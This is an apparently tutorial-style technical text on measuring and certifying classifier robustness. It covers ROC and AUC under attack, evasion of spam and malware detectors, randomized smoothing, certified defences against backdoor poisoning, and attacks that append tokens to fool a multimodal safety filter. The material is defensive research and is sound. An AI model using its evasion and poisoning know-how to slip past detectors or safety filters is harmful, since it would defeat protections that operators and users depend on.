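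An attacker may also want false positives, for example to get a competitor's legitimate emails blocked. If the attacker can alter both classes and the cutoff stays at 0.83, the false-positive rate rises to 3.4% and the true-positive rate is again 57%. A defender who cannot accept more than 1% false positives has to raise the cutoff to 1.33, and the classifier then catches only 37% of positives. If the defender keeps this higher cutoff permanently, the classifier catches 57% of positives instead of 75% when nobody attacks.

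The table gives the true-positive rate for three limits on false positives, with the cutoff always set to meet the limit.

| False-positive rate | No attack | Only positives attacked | Both classes attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 46% | 28% | 14% |
| 1% | 75% | 57% | 37% |
| 10% | 96% | 89% | 76% |
| AUC | 0.983 | 0.961 | 0.921 |

All the percentages come from the earlier formula for two Gaussian classes. A one-sided attack reduces the distance d from 3 to 3 - ε, and a two-sided attack reduces it to 3 - 2ε. Therefore, once the defender resets the cutoff, a two-sided attack does as much damage as a one-sided attack with twice the budget.

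### Why the AUC hides the damage

At a false-positive rate of 1%, the two-sided attack halves the true-positive rate, but the AUC only falls from 0.983 to 0.921. The AUC averages the true-positive rate over all false-positive rates from 0 to 100%, so the range up to 1% contributes at most 0.01. A classifier that detected no positives at false-positive rates up to 1% and all of them at higher rates would have an AUC of 0.99.

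*Noise Sensitivity-Based Energy Efficient and Robust Adversary Detection in Neural Networks* (2021) uses the AUC to measure robustness because it does not depend on a threshold or on well-calibrated scores. The AUC is reasonable for comparing scores before anyone has decided how to use them. But a deployed system runs at one threshold, and its users can usually tolerate only a limited number of false alarms.

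For example, PyPI, the main public repository of Python packages, receives far more harmless packages than malicious ones. In *One Detector Fits All*, Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues (2025) ran a malware detector on about 122,000 releases that appeared there over 80 days. At a nominal false-positive rate of 1%, it raised 1,210 false alarms, or about 15 a day. They report that PyPI had abandoned an earlier scanning trial after two years because it produced too many false positives. They therefore set their detector to a false-positive rate of 0.1% for PyPI's maintainers, but 10% for a company that monitored only the 1,596 packages it used. Each needs to know the true-positive rate at its own false-positive rate, which the AUC doesn't give.

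The AUC can also exaggerate the effect of an attack. *DRAUC* (2023) considers a dataset with one positive example scored 0.99 and 99 negatives scored 0.01. Moving the positive below the negatives reduces the AUC from 1 to 0, because every pair that the AUC compares includes this example. Yet a cutoff at 0.5 classifies 99% of the examples correctly. The average move is only about 0.01 per example, so the attack fits within a small Wasserstein distance but not within a per-example perturbation budget of 0.1.

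### Three curves that share a name

An "ROC curve under attack" can mean three different things:

- **Fixed attack:** The evaluator generates one set of attacked inputs, then moves the threshold across their scores.
- **Re-optimised attack:** The evaluator finds the best attack for each threshold separately.
- **Best attainable curve:** For each limit on false positives under attack, this curve gives the highest true-positive rate that any rule could guarantee.

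*GAT* (2019) uses the first method. It attacks the negatives once for each detector, combines them with unaltered positives and calculates the AUC.

If a fixed attack lowers every positive score and raises every negative score as far as the budget allows, no other attack can do more damage at any threshold. The shift of 0.5 does this in the running example. All three curves coincide there because no rule can separate the two shifted distributions better than a cutoff.

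The first two curves differ if the attack stops as soon as it succeeds. Suppose the attacker alters only positives, lowers their scores just enough to get below the cutoff of 0.83, and leaves a score unchanged if the budget is too small for that. The true-positive rate at this cutoff is 57%, as before. If the evaluator lowers the cutoff to 0.7 and reuses the same attacked inputs, the true-positive rate appears to rise to 79%, while the false-positive rate rises only from 1% to 1.4%. But an attacker who knew the new cutoff could reduce the true-positive rate to 62%.

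Some real attacks stop early in this way. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) uses one called MalGuise, which alters the control flow of a malicious program without changing what the program does. MalGuise stops once the detector's score drops below the threshold, so they ran it separately for three false-positive rates to generate training examples. Their other attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly changes the input features in the direction that increases the detector's loss. It does not depend on the threshold.

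The first curve can also mislead if the attack has a different aim. In an example from *AdAUC* (2022), an attack designed to reduce accuracy lowered it from 0.8 to 0.6 but raised the AUC from 0.714 to 0.762. This can happen because accuracy depends only on which side of the threshold each score falls, whereas the AUC depends on the order of the scores.

Claims about a particular classifier's worst case require the second curve, with an optimal attack at each threshold. Real attacks are searches that may miss the best option, so the true-positive rate measured under them is only an upper limit on the worst-case rate. That measured rate also depends on which attack is used. In Li and colleagues' experiments, PGD always succeeded against the undefended detector, while MalGuise succeeded 13% of the time. Training a detector against either attack gave it no protection against the other.

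The best attainable curve is an upper limit for every classifier, but a particular classifier's curve may fall below it. If the class distributions are known and a classifier's measured curve lies above the best attainable one by more than sampling error, a stronger attack must exist than the one used in the evaluation.

### Plotting performance against attack strength

An ROC curve under attack shows how the true-positive and false-positive rates change with the threshold for one attack budget. Evaluators can instead choose one performance measure and see how it changes with the budget. Biggio and colleagues made this part of a general method they called security evaluation. The designer first states the attacker's goal, what the attacker knows, and which inputs and features the attacker can change. The designer then simulates the best attack under these assumptions, builds a test set from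 the results, and repeats the test with increasingly strong attacks.

One of their applications was a spam filter that adds up a weight for each word in an email. They trained it on 10,000 emails from a 2007 collection and tested it on the next 10,000. The attacker knew all the weights and could change up to n words in each spam email, by inserting words typical of legitimate mail or disguising words typical of spam. The attacker's best strategy is to start with the available changes whose weights are largest in absolute value. This gives each email the lowest score possible with n changes, so it is the worst attack for the filter at every threshold.

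Biggio and colleagues measured performance by the area under the ROC curve for false-positive rates up to 10%, because blocking legitimate mail is much worse than letting some spam through. They compared eight filters, each using one of two learning methods and between 1,000 and 20,000 words. All eight performed about equally well without an attack, but under attack their performance fell at very different rates, reaching zero after 30 to 50 changed words. Logistic regression with 20,000 words was clearly the best at every attack strength, an advantage that tests on clean emails alone would not have shown.

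These filters are simple by current standards, but the method remains useful. *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) criticises the common practice of testing image classifiers at one perturbation size, often the same size as in training. It proposes plotting accuracy against perturbation size and measuring the area under the curve. Like the AUC, this area is an average, so high accuracy at large perturbations can offset low accuracy at small ones.

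The budget must also mean the same thing throughout the plot. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) tests a detector that rejects more inputs when the defender asks for protection against larger changes. As this declared budget rises from 0.05 to 0.5, the true-positive rate for one adversarially trained network rises from 92.0% to 98.4%, and the false-positive rate from 4.0% to 29.8%. Because both rates rise, the higher true-positive rate does not show that larger attacks are easier to detect.

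### Recent results at low false-positive rates

Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) compared 30 Windows malware detectors in *EXE-Bench*. They set the thresholds to give a false-positive rate of 1%, except for models with certified predictions, whose voting rule they left unchanged. The attacks altered malicious programs without breaking them, for example by overwriting an unused part of the file header or adding content from harmless programs. The robustness score is the area under a curve of detection rate against the number of changed bytes, scaled to between 0 and 1. They measured performance on unattacked files with the F1 score, which combines the true-positive rate with the share of flagged files that are malware.

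| Detector | Input | F1 on clean files | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER GBDT | Features designed by experts | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| BBDnn | First 100 KB of the file | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| MalConv | First 2 MB of the file | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| ResNet18 | The file as a greyscale image | 0.97 | 0.01 |

Detectors that are almost equally good on clean files can therefore differ greatly under attack. ResNet18 failed even against the weakest attacks. BBDnn's high score may be partly an artefact, as Ponte and colleagues acknowledge, because much of the added content falls outside the part of the file it reads. The scores average over many attacked files, including files made to evade other detectors, and the certified models were too slow to attack directly, so the scores do not measure worst-case performance.

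Montaruli and colleagues' study of Python packages reports the true-positive rate itself. On a benchmark of about 3,200 malicious and 3,400 harmless packages, their best detector caught 95% of malicious packages at a false-positive rate of 1%. After an automated search disguised the malicious code to lower the detector's score, the detector caught only 24%. Training on disguised packages raised this to 87%, even when the search was rerun against the retrained detector. The attack was one-sided, since it left the harmless packages unchanged.

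On the 80 days of real releases, the retrained detector caught 246 of the 354 known malicious packages, compared with 242 for the original. Only about a quarter of the malicious packages that either detector found used any of these disguises, so the extra training had little to improve. The benchmark result suggests that the difference will be much larger if attackers start to use the disguises more often.

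The share of attacked images that a detector catches can also depend heavily on the permitted false-positive rate. In one test from *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), the detector looks for images altered by a simple one-step attack. It catches 95% of them at a false-positive rate of 10%, 87% at 5% and only 58% at 1%. The best setting depends partly on how rare attacks are.

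## How does the Neyman-Pearson lemma certify a prediction?

Certification proves that no change to an input within a certain distance, called the certified radius, can alter the classifier's prediction. A failed attack does not prove this, because a stronger attack might have succeeded. Randomised smoothing can certify predictions for neural networks of any size. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) write in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that Lecuyer and colleagues proposed it as a provable defence and Li and colleagues strengthened the guarantee, but that both methods gave smaller radii than necessary. Cohen and colleagues found the exact radius with an argument like the Neyman-Pearson lemma.

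### From noisy copies to a radius

Smoothing starts from a base classifier, which can be any classifier at all. To classify an input x, the defender:

1. adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every feature of x;
2. runs the base classifier on the noisy copy;
3. repeats this many times and returns the most frequent answer.

Let A be that answer, and let p be the probability that the base classifier answers A on a noisy copy. The derivation treats p as known. In practice the defender estimates p from a sample, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong.

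When an adversary replaces x with x + δ, the noisy copies scatter around x + δ instead. If the length of δ, written ‖δ‖, is small compared with σ, the two distributions of noisy copies overlap heavily, and the probability of A cannot fall much. The worst case is the classifier that returns A least often around x + δ, among all classifiers that return A on noisy copies of x with probability at least p. If even that classifier returns A more than half the time around x + δ, then δ cannot change the smoothed prediction.

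The base classifier can be treated as a test of H0, that the noise is centred on x, against H1, that it is centred on x + δ. Returning A counts as accepting H0, and returning any other class counts as accepting H1. The Type I error is then the probability of another class around x, which is at most 1 - p. The Type II error is the probability of A around x + δ, and the defender needs to know how small this can be. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the likelihood-ratio test with Type I error 1 - p has the smallest Type II error of any test whose Type I error is at most 1 - p.

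For a noisy copy z, the likelihood ratio is

L(z) = exp(δᵀ(z - x)/σ² - ‖δ‖²/(2σ²)).

It depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of δ, and it rises with that distance. The worst-case classifier therefore divides the input space with a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. It answers A when

δᵀ(z - x)/‖δ‖ ≤ σΦ⁻¹(p),

and gives another answer beyond that boundary. Around x, the noise in the direction of δ has mean 0 and standard deviation σ, so the probability of A is p, as required. Around x + δ the mean is ‖δ‖, and the probability of A falls to

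Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) - ‖δ‖/σ).

This is more than one half exactly when ‖δ‖ is less than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p),

which is the certified radius for two classes. For example, if σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, then Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the radius is 1.16.

| Length of the change | Lowest possible probability of A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 0.5 | 90.8% |
| 1.0 | 62.8% |
| 1.16 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 25% |

The formula is the trade-off function for two Gaussians whose means are d = ‖δ‖/σ standard deviations apart, evaluated at α = 1 - p. A change of length 1.5 separates the means by three standard deviations, the same as for the two classes in the running example, so the 25% in the last row is that example's miss rate at a false-positive rate of 1%.

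With more than two classes, the defender can also use an upper limit on the probability of the runner-up. Let p_A and p_B be the probabilities of the two leading answers. Around x + δ, A keeps at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) - ‖δ‖/σ), and the same argument shows that the runner-up has at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ). Setting these equal gives

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) - Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

A prediction can then have a positive radius even if A gets less than half of the votes. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.4 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.26.

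### Why the lemma applies exactly

The lemma's first condition is that both distributions are fixed and known. Most uses of the lemma in machine learning do not meet this condition. Certification does, because the two distributions describe noise that the defender chose, and the proof does not depend on the distribution of photographs.

The adversary still chooses δ, which makes H1 composite. But the bound depends only on the length of δ and falls as that length grows, so the worst case is any δ of the maximum allowed length, regardless of direction.

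The second condition, that the rule may be any function of the observation, is also harmless. A real network may be unable to represent the worst-case classifier, but then the smoothed prediction is at least as robust as the bound implies. The earlier transport bound limited what any classifier could distinguish, which was bad for the defender, who wanted to separate two classes. Here the same kind of limit helps, because the defender wants the classifier to treat x and x + δ alike.

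The certificate guarantees only that the prediction stays the same. If the smoothed classifier mislabels the original input, it will mislabel every input within the radius too. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least a given size.

### What "tight" means

Cohen and colleagues call their guarantee tight because no larger radius follows from p alone. For any δ longer than R, some base classifier, such as the one with the flat boundary, has the same p around x but a different smoothed prediction at x + δ. Since this holds in every direction, the perturbations for which p is enough to guarantee the same prediction form a ball of radius R.

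For linear classifiers, the certified radius equals the true radius. In the running example, smoothing leaves the cutoff at 0 because the noise is symmetric. With noise of σ = 0.5, a score of 0.8 has p = Φ(1.6) = 94.5%, so the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8, which is the actual distance to the cutoff. The certified accuracy at a distance of 0.5 is 84.1%, which matches the lowest attainable error of 15.9% under attack.

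A network may be far more robust than its certificate guarantees. Suppose the base classifier outputs A whenever z lies within a fixed distance of x, chosen so that p = 0.99. For a colour photograph with 224 × 224 pixels (150,528 features) and σ = 0.5, the smoothed prediction would stay the same under any change to x of length up to about 18. The certified radius is still 1.16, because a classifier with a flat boundary could have produced the same p. Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, note that assuming the worst-case classifier may be too pessimistic, and that better certificates may need more information about the network, such as a limit on how fast its output can change.

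### The price in accuracy

The radius grows with σ if p stays the same, but p usually falls because noisier images are harder to classify. The noise is also much larger than the changes it protects against. With σ = 0.5, the noise added to a 224 × 224 photograph has a typical length of 194. A network trained only on clean photographs performs poorly at this noise level, so Cohen and colleagues trained their base classifiers on noisy images.

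They tested the method on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, using 500 test images and a standard network called ResNet-50.

| Radius | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified accuracy | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| Accuracy without an attack | 67% | 57% | 57% | 44% |
| Noise σ | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

A change of length 1.0 could turn one pixel from black to white, or alter each of 1,000 pixels by 8 of the 255 brightness steps. In 2019, smoothing was the only certified defence shown to be feasible on full-size ImageNet photographs. The table is a historical starting point and does not show what later methods can certify.

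The formula for the radius does not contain the number of pixels, but a larger image can have a larger radius because it tolerates more noise. Changing every pixel by the same amount produces a δ four times as long in a 224 × 224 image as in a 56 × 56 one, so the larger image needs four times the radius for the same protection per pixel. Averaging each block of 16 pixels in the larger image reduces the standard deviation of the noise by a factor of four. σ can therefore be four times as large for the same legibility, and the radius grows in proportion.

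Gaussian smoothing is weaker against an ℓ∞ adversary, who can alter every pixel slightly. If each of d features changes by at most ε, the whole change can have a Euclidean length as large as ε√d. For the photograph above, a radius of 1.16 covers only ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.003, less than one brightness step.

### When the likelihood ratio is too complicated

Some smoothing schemes combine several kinds of randomness, which may make the likelihood ratio impossible to compute. A privacy guarantee can then serve as the robustness certificate. Dong and colleagues call a randomised procedure f-differentially private if, for any two datasets that differ in one person's record, the trade-off function of the two output distributions is never below a given function f. If the same condition holds for any two inputs within the perturbation budget of each other, the probability of A after an attack is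 at least f(1 - p). *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) credits this result to Lyu and colleagues.

When the trade-off function cannot be computed, the defender may still be able to compute an f-divergence, which is the average of f(L(z)) over noisy copies of the original input. Here f stands for any convex function with f(1) = 0. Total variation distance and KL divergence are both f-divergences. Running a classifier on the noisy copies cannot increase the divergence, so the divergence between the vote shares before and after the attack is at most the divergence between the two noise distributions. The defender finds the lowest vote share for A that this limit allows, and the prediction is safe if A still wins with that share.

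The price is a smaller radius. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the possible certificates are:

| What the defender knows about the two noise distributions | Lowest probability of A at distance 1.0 | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 30.7% | 0.66 |
| KL divergence | 41.9% | 0.90 |
| Full trade-off function | 62.8% | 1.16 |

Total variation gives a loose bound here because it measures the largest difference in probability over all events. At a distance of 0.66, the event with the largest difference has a probability of about 25% around x. A base classifier with p = 0.99 returns a class other than A only 1% of the time around x, so those answers cannot cover that event.

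A whole family of divergences can recover the exact answer. For any k ≥ 0, the hockey-stick divergence H_k is the largest value of P₁(N) - k·P₀(N) over all events N. Taking N to be "the answer is not A" gives

probability of A around x + δ ≥ 1 - k(1 - p) - H_k.

Setting k = 1 gives the total variation bound. The best k is the threshold of the likelihood-ratio test. In the example, at a distance of 1.0, this threshold is about 14 and the resulting bound is exactly 62.8%. Knowing H_k for every k is equivalent to knowing the trade-off function.

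Dong and colleagues cite a theorem by Blackwell, which states that one pair of distributions is at least as hard to tell apart as another at every Type I error exactly when some random procedure can turn the easier pair into the harder one. The theorem implies that no divergence contains more information than the trade-off function, as long as processing the data never increases that divergence. The advantage of the hockey-stick form is computational, because it is much easier to combine across several sources of noise.

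### Poisoned training data

An adversary may also tamper with the training data, which is called poisoning. In a backdoor attack, the adversary poisons the training data and later adds a trigger to a test input. Smoothing can protect against both attacks if the defender treats the training set and the test input as one input. The defender trains many models on randomised versions of the training set and combines their predictions on the test input by vote.

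*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) describes an earlier defence, RAB, that adds Gaussian noise to every training example. The formula for the radius then applies directly. If the adversary alters m examples by at most ε each, the training set moves by at most ε√m, which must be less than σΦ⁻¹(p) to certify the prediction. With σ = 0.5, altering 50 examples by 1 each shifts the training set by about 14 standard deviations, so p would have to be within about 10⁻⁴⁵ of 1. More noise would reduce the shift in standard deviations but make the training data useless.

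Rose and Oprea combine noise with bagging, which trains each model on a small random sample of the data. Most samples contain few or no poisoned examples. But the distribution of a randomised training set is then a mixture with one component for every possible sample. With 10,000 examples and samples of 100, drawn with replacement, there are 10⁴⁰⁰ components, so a Neyman-Pearson test is infeasible.

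Using divergences avoids this calculation. Rose and Oprea pair each sample from the original data with the sample at the same positions in the poisoned data. If s of the examples in a sample are poisoned, the noisy versions of the pair are at most ε√s/σ standard deviations apart. Any f-divergence between the mixtures is at most its average over the pairs. That average needs only one term for each value of s, so the 10⁴⁰⁰ components reduce to 101 terms.

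Suppose 50 of the 10,000 examples are poisoned, with ε = 1, σ = 0.5, two classes and no trigger. About 61% of samples contain no poisoned example. For bagging without noise, we have to assume that a single poisoned example can control a model, so the total variation distance can be as large as 39%, and a certificate requires p to be above 89%. With noise, the models trained on one or two poisoned examples are also partly protected, so the distance is at most 28% and p only has to be above 78%. The noise also makes each model less accurate, so whether adding it helps depends on how much p falls.

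In an experiment with handwritten 1s and 7s, the adversary could move training images and the test image by a distance of up to 1 each. RAB's certified accuracy was trivial once more than 0.5% of the training images were poisoned, whereas Rose and Oprea's method still had a certified accuracy of over 45% when 2% were poisoned. The noise helped mainly when the limit on each change, ε, was tight. On all ten digits, the method's certificates were clearly better than those of plain bagging at ε = 1, but nearly the same at ε = 2. The method also takes a lot of computation, since the digit experiments used 10,000 trained models.

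*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* randomizes the training procedure itself. Its main example is DP-SGD, a privacy-preserving method that draws random examples at each step, limits each one's influence on the model and adds Gaussian noise to the update. For each step, privacy researchers have found a simple pair of distributions that is at least as easy to tell apart as the outputs on clean and poisoned data. The log-likelihood ratios of the steps add, so one can compute the distribution of their sum numerically and convert it into a certificate. Gaussian noise on the test input counts as one more step.

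If the adversary may add or remove m examples, it is better to calculate a separate trade-off curve for each mix of additions and removals. A single trade-off function covering every mix has to be convex, but the pointwise minimum of the separate curves may not be. When it isn't, the single function lies below that minimum in places and gives a weaker certificate.

The same paper gives a closed formula for a simpler scheme, which splits the training data into N parts and trains one model on each. If T is the trade-off function for the noise on the test input, a combined attack that also makes m changes to the training data has the trade-off function

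(1 - m/N) × T(α / (1 - m/N)),

as long as α is at most 1 - m/N. The first factor is there because the adversary may control m of the N models. The worst-case classifier can also concentrate all its votes against A on clean inputs in the other models, which increases the α available there. With 100 parts, σ = 0.5 and p = 0.95, a change of length 0.5 to the test input leaves A with at least 74% of the votes. If the adversary also makes 10 changes to the training data, the guarantee falls to 65%, which is still enough to certify the prediction.

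### Text and images together

A safety filter may have to judge a picture and caption that are each harmless alone but harmful together. An adversary can change the text, the image or both. Delattre and colleagues smooth the text by replacing random tokens (words or word fragments) and the image by adding Gaussian noise.

Certifying the text and the image separately does not guarantee that the prediction withstands an attack on both. Suppose p = 0.95, and the adversary can move the image by 0.8 with σ = 0.5. If only the image changes, A keeps at least 51.8% of the votes. Suppose changing the text raises the probability of one outcome of the text noise from 10% to 50%. If only the text changes, A keeps at least 75%. Neither attack alone changes the prediction, but together they can reduce A's share to 40%.

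The likelihood ratios of the text and the image multiply, so weak evidence from both can combine into strong evidence. The worst-case classifier bases its decision on the product, and separate thresholds for the text and the image cannot describe such a rule.

Delattre and colleagues therefore apply the lemma to the product of the two ratios. With text alone, many noisy copies can share the same likelihood ratio, and the worst-case test may have to break ties at random to reach the required error. The Gaussian noise on the image removes the need for this by spreading the ratios out, so a single threshold always gives exactly the required error. The defender solves for this threshold numerically for each permitted change to the text and takes the worst result.

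They tested this on LLaVA-Guard, a model that classifies combinations of text and images as safe or unsafe. The test used 400 internet memes that the model classified as unsafe only when given both the text and the image. The adversary could append tokens to the text and alter the image. The table covers 100 examples for which at least one method produced a certificate.

| Smoothing | Average image radius | Average number of appended tokens |
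|---|---|---|
| Image only | 3.99 | 0 |
| Text only | 0 | 3.26 |
| Both | 3.76 (with one appended token) | 3.07 |

Protecting both parts therefore gave only slightly worse results than protecting one. However, the radii depend heavily on the decision threshold. The smoothed filter labels an input unsafe if more than 0.0046% of its noisy copies look unsafe, rather than more than half. For a threshold τ and a change to the image alone, the radius is σ(Φ⁻¹(p) - Φ⁻¹(τ)). With σ = 1, an input that looks unsafe in half of its noisy copies has a radius of 3.91 at this threshold, but zero at a threshold of one half. With such a low threshold, the filter also flags a harmless input if more than about one in 22,000 of its noisy copies looks unsafe, so judging the filter's usefulness requires its false-positive rate as well as the radii.

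The guarantee also weakens quickly when the adversary can add more text. With σ = 0.5 and an image change of 0.5, certified accuracy was 38% with three appended tokens and almost zero with five.

### Quantum classifiers

A quantum classifier measures the state of a quantum system, such as a few qubits, and returns the most likely outcome. Measurement is inherently random, so the defender does not have to add noise to get outcome probabilities. *Optimal provable robustness of quantum classification via quantum hypothesis testing* (Weber, Liu and colleagues, 2021) treats the measurement as a test between the original state (H0) and the state after an attack (H1). The quantum version of the Neyman-Pearson lemma gives the lowest Type II error of any measurement whose Type I error is at most 1 - p. If this Type II error is above one half, the attack cannot change the prediction.

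For pure states, which are states without any classical uncertainty, the condition has a simple geometric form. Such a state is a vector of length 1, and the probability of outcome A is cos²(a), where a is the angle between the vector and the space of states that always give A. If an attack turns the vector by an angle b, the worst case is a turn directly away from that space, which leaves a probability of cos²(a + b). This stays above one half as long as a + b is below 45°. In terms of the fidelity, which for pure states is cos²(b), the condition is

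fidelity > 1/2 + √(p(1 - p)).

With p = 0.9, the angle a is 18.4°, so the attack may turn the vector by up to 26.6°, which corresponds to a fidelity of 0.8. In a one-qubit example, Weber and colleagues consider an attack that turns the vector by 30°. The lowest Type II error is then 0.44, so a classifier with p = 0.9 on the original state might change its answer.

A simpler bound requires the trace distance, the quantum counterpart of total variation distance, to be below p - 1/2. In this example, that limit is 0.40, compared with 0.447 for the testing bound. As in the classical case, the simpler bound does not use the constraint that the measurement must give A with probability p on the original state.

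The fidelity condition also holds for mixed states, which include classical uncertainty, for example from faulty hardware. Weber and colleagues proved that the condition is tight for two classes, and for more classes when the defender knows only p. They left open whether it is still tight when the defender also knows that the runner-up's probability is below 1 - p.

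## How much can a finite number of trials show about a model's robustness?

A smoothing certificate depends on p, the probability that the base classifier gives its most likely answer on a noisy copy of the input. The defender has to estimate p by running the model on a sample of noisy copies. The hypotheses are then about the model, and each run is one observation.

An auditor who calls a model robust may mean any of three things.

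| Claim | One trial | Dangerous error |
|---|---|---|
| No change shorter than R alters the smoothed prediction | Classifying one noisy copy | Overestimating p, which makes R too large |
| Random changes cause errors less often than a stated limit | Classifying one randomly changed input | Accepting a model whose failure rate is above the limit |
| No change within the budget ε causes an error | Running one attack | Taking a failed attack as proof |

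The dangerous error is to call a fragile model robust. A small significance level α limits this error only if the null hypothesis H0 is "not robust", because if H0 is "robust", the error is Type II, which α does not control.

### A lower bound on p

Cohen and colleagues use two samples for each input. They classify 100 noisy copies to guess the most common answer, A, then 100,000 fresh copies to count how often A appears. The second sample has to be fresh because the most frequent answer in a sample tends to be overrepresented in it. If the guess is wrong, A will usually make up less than half of the answers in the second sample, and the procedure then gives no certificate.

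Suppose k of the n fresh copies return A. The Clopper-Pearson lower bound is the value of p at which the probability that k or more copies return A is exactly α. At any smaller p, a count this high would be less likely. Over repeated sampling, the bound exceeds the true p with probability at most α. The defender uses the bound in place of p in the radius formula, σΦ⁻¹(p).

If all n copies agree, the bound p satisfies pⁿ = α, so p = α^(1/n). With 100,000 copies and α = 0.001, p is 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.81σ. The defender cannot certify a larger radius, even if the base classifier always returns A and the true radius is infinite.

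| Noisy copies | Certified radius if 99% agree | Certified radius if all agree |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.35σ | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 1.98σ | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 2.21σ | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 2.29σ | 3.81σ |

If the defender knew that p was 0.99, the radius would be 2.33σ, so using more than 10,000 copies adds little for such an input. The number of copies matters more when the votes are unanimous, but the maximum radius grows slowly as copies are added. A radius of 4σ takes about 218,000 copies, and 5σ takes about 24 million.

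Because of the cap, no certificate with σ = 0.5 and 100,000 copies can reach a radius of 2.0. Cohen and colleagues' summary table nevertheless lists σ = 0.5 for their certified accuracy of 19% at that radius. Their detailed results show that they obtained this accuracy with σ = 1.0, for which the accuracy without an attack is 44%, not the 57% listed in the table.

The result also depends on which bound is used. *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) allows either Clopper-Pearson intervals or Hoeffding's inequality, which is simpler but looser. If all 100,000 copies receive the same label, Hoeffding's inequality gives only p ≥ 0.994, which would lower the cap on a Gaussian radius to 2.52σ.

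The certificate describes an ideal classifier that takes the majority vote over infinitely many noisy copies of an input. A deployed classifier uses a finite number and should abstain when the vote is close. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues' version abstained on 12% of photographs with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. The certificate limits wrong answers but not abstentions, which an adversary can make much more common by moving an input almost as far as the certified radius, where the vote may be nearly even.

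### How many noisy copies are enough?

Researchers usually fix α at 0.001 and n at 100,000. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, points out that this leaves implicit β, the probability of refusing a certificate to an input that qualifies for one. For most inputs, β is then far smaller than necessary. If p is 0.5 and the question is whether it exceeds 0.4, 1,000 copies reduce the chance of a wrong decision to about two in a billion. For an input close to the threshold, 100,000 copies may be too few, and the defender cannot draw more and test again because the first test has used all of the permitted error probability.

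Voráček also improves the interval. Because the count k is a whole number, the ordinary Clopper-Pearson bound usually has an error rate below the permitted α. The improved version draws a random number W between 0 and 1 and multiplies the probability of exactly k agreeing copies by W. This works like the random tie-breaking in the Neyman-Pearson lemma, which Voráček uses to prove that no other valid interval excludes wrong values of p more often.

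For a unanimous vote, the randomised bound is (α/W)^(1/n), which is never below the ordinary one. The gain is small. With 100,000 copies, the cap on the radius rises from 3.81σ to a median of 3.84σ. The radius also depends on W, which is unrelated to the model. If W is below α, a unanimous vote gives an infinite radius. The guarantee no longer holds if the defender redraws W until the radius looks good.

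Stopping early saves much more. But a defender cannot simply compute an ordinary interval after every copy and stop at the first success, because each look at the data adds another chance of error. A confidence sequence solves this by providing an interval after every observation, with probability at least 1 - α that all of the intervals contain p.

One way to build a confidence sequence is to imagine a bet against each candidate value p₀. The gambler starts with one unit of money. Before each noisy copy, the gambler uses the earlier copies to estimate the probability q̂ that the next one will return A. If it does, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by q̂/p₀, and otherwise by (1 - q̂)/(1 - p₀). When p₀ is the true value, the expected multiplier is

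p₀ × q̂/p₀ + (1 - p₀) × (1 - q̂)/(1 - p₀) = 1,

so the game is fair. By Ville's inequality, the wealth in a fair game ever reaches 1/α with probability at most α. The defender therefore rules out p₀ once the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 1,000 for α = 0.001. The wealth is a likelihood ratio in which a running estimate takes the place of a fixed H1.

Voráček compared this method with an earlier one from *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2021), which had reduced the number of noisy copies by a factor of up to 55. The earlier method starts with a small sample and uses larger ones only if it cannot certify the radius, dividing α equally among the stages. The table gives the average number of copies needed to decide whether a CIFAR-10 image has a given certified radius, for two training runs of the same kind of network with σ = 1.

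| Radius | Staged sampling, first network | Betting, first network | Staged sampling, second network | Betting, second network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,976 | 531 | 4,150 | 2,206 |
| 1.25 | 3,593 | 2,169 | 2,266 | 1,665 |
| 2.0 | 4,623 | 2,130 | 4,760 | 3,932 |

The betting method needed fewer copies in every case, by a factor of between 1.2 and 3.7. Both methods needed far fewer than the usual 100,000 because the question was a yes-or-no one about a single radius. Estimating p to within 0.01 still took the betting method about 200,000 copies on average.

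### Failure rates under random changes

Suppose an auditor applies 299 independent random changes to an input and the classifier gets all of them right. If its failure rate were 1% or more, this would happen with probability at most 0.99²⁹⁹, which is just under 5%. The auditor can therefore reject "the failure rate is at least 1%" at the 5% level. If the classifier fails once, the auditor needs 473 trials to reach the same conclusion, so the auditor has to decide in advance how many failures to allow. Rejecting a failure rate of one in a million or more at the same level takes about three million trials without a failure.

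This test often rejects good models. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1% has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 trials. The result also applies only to the distribution of changes that the auditor sampled from. A low failure rate under Gaussian noise does not imply a low rate in fog.

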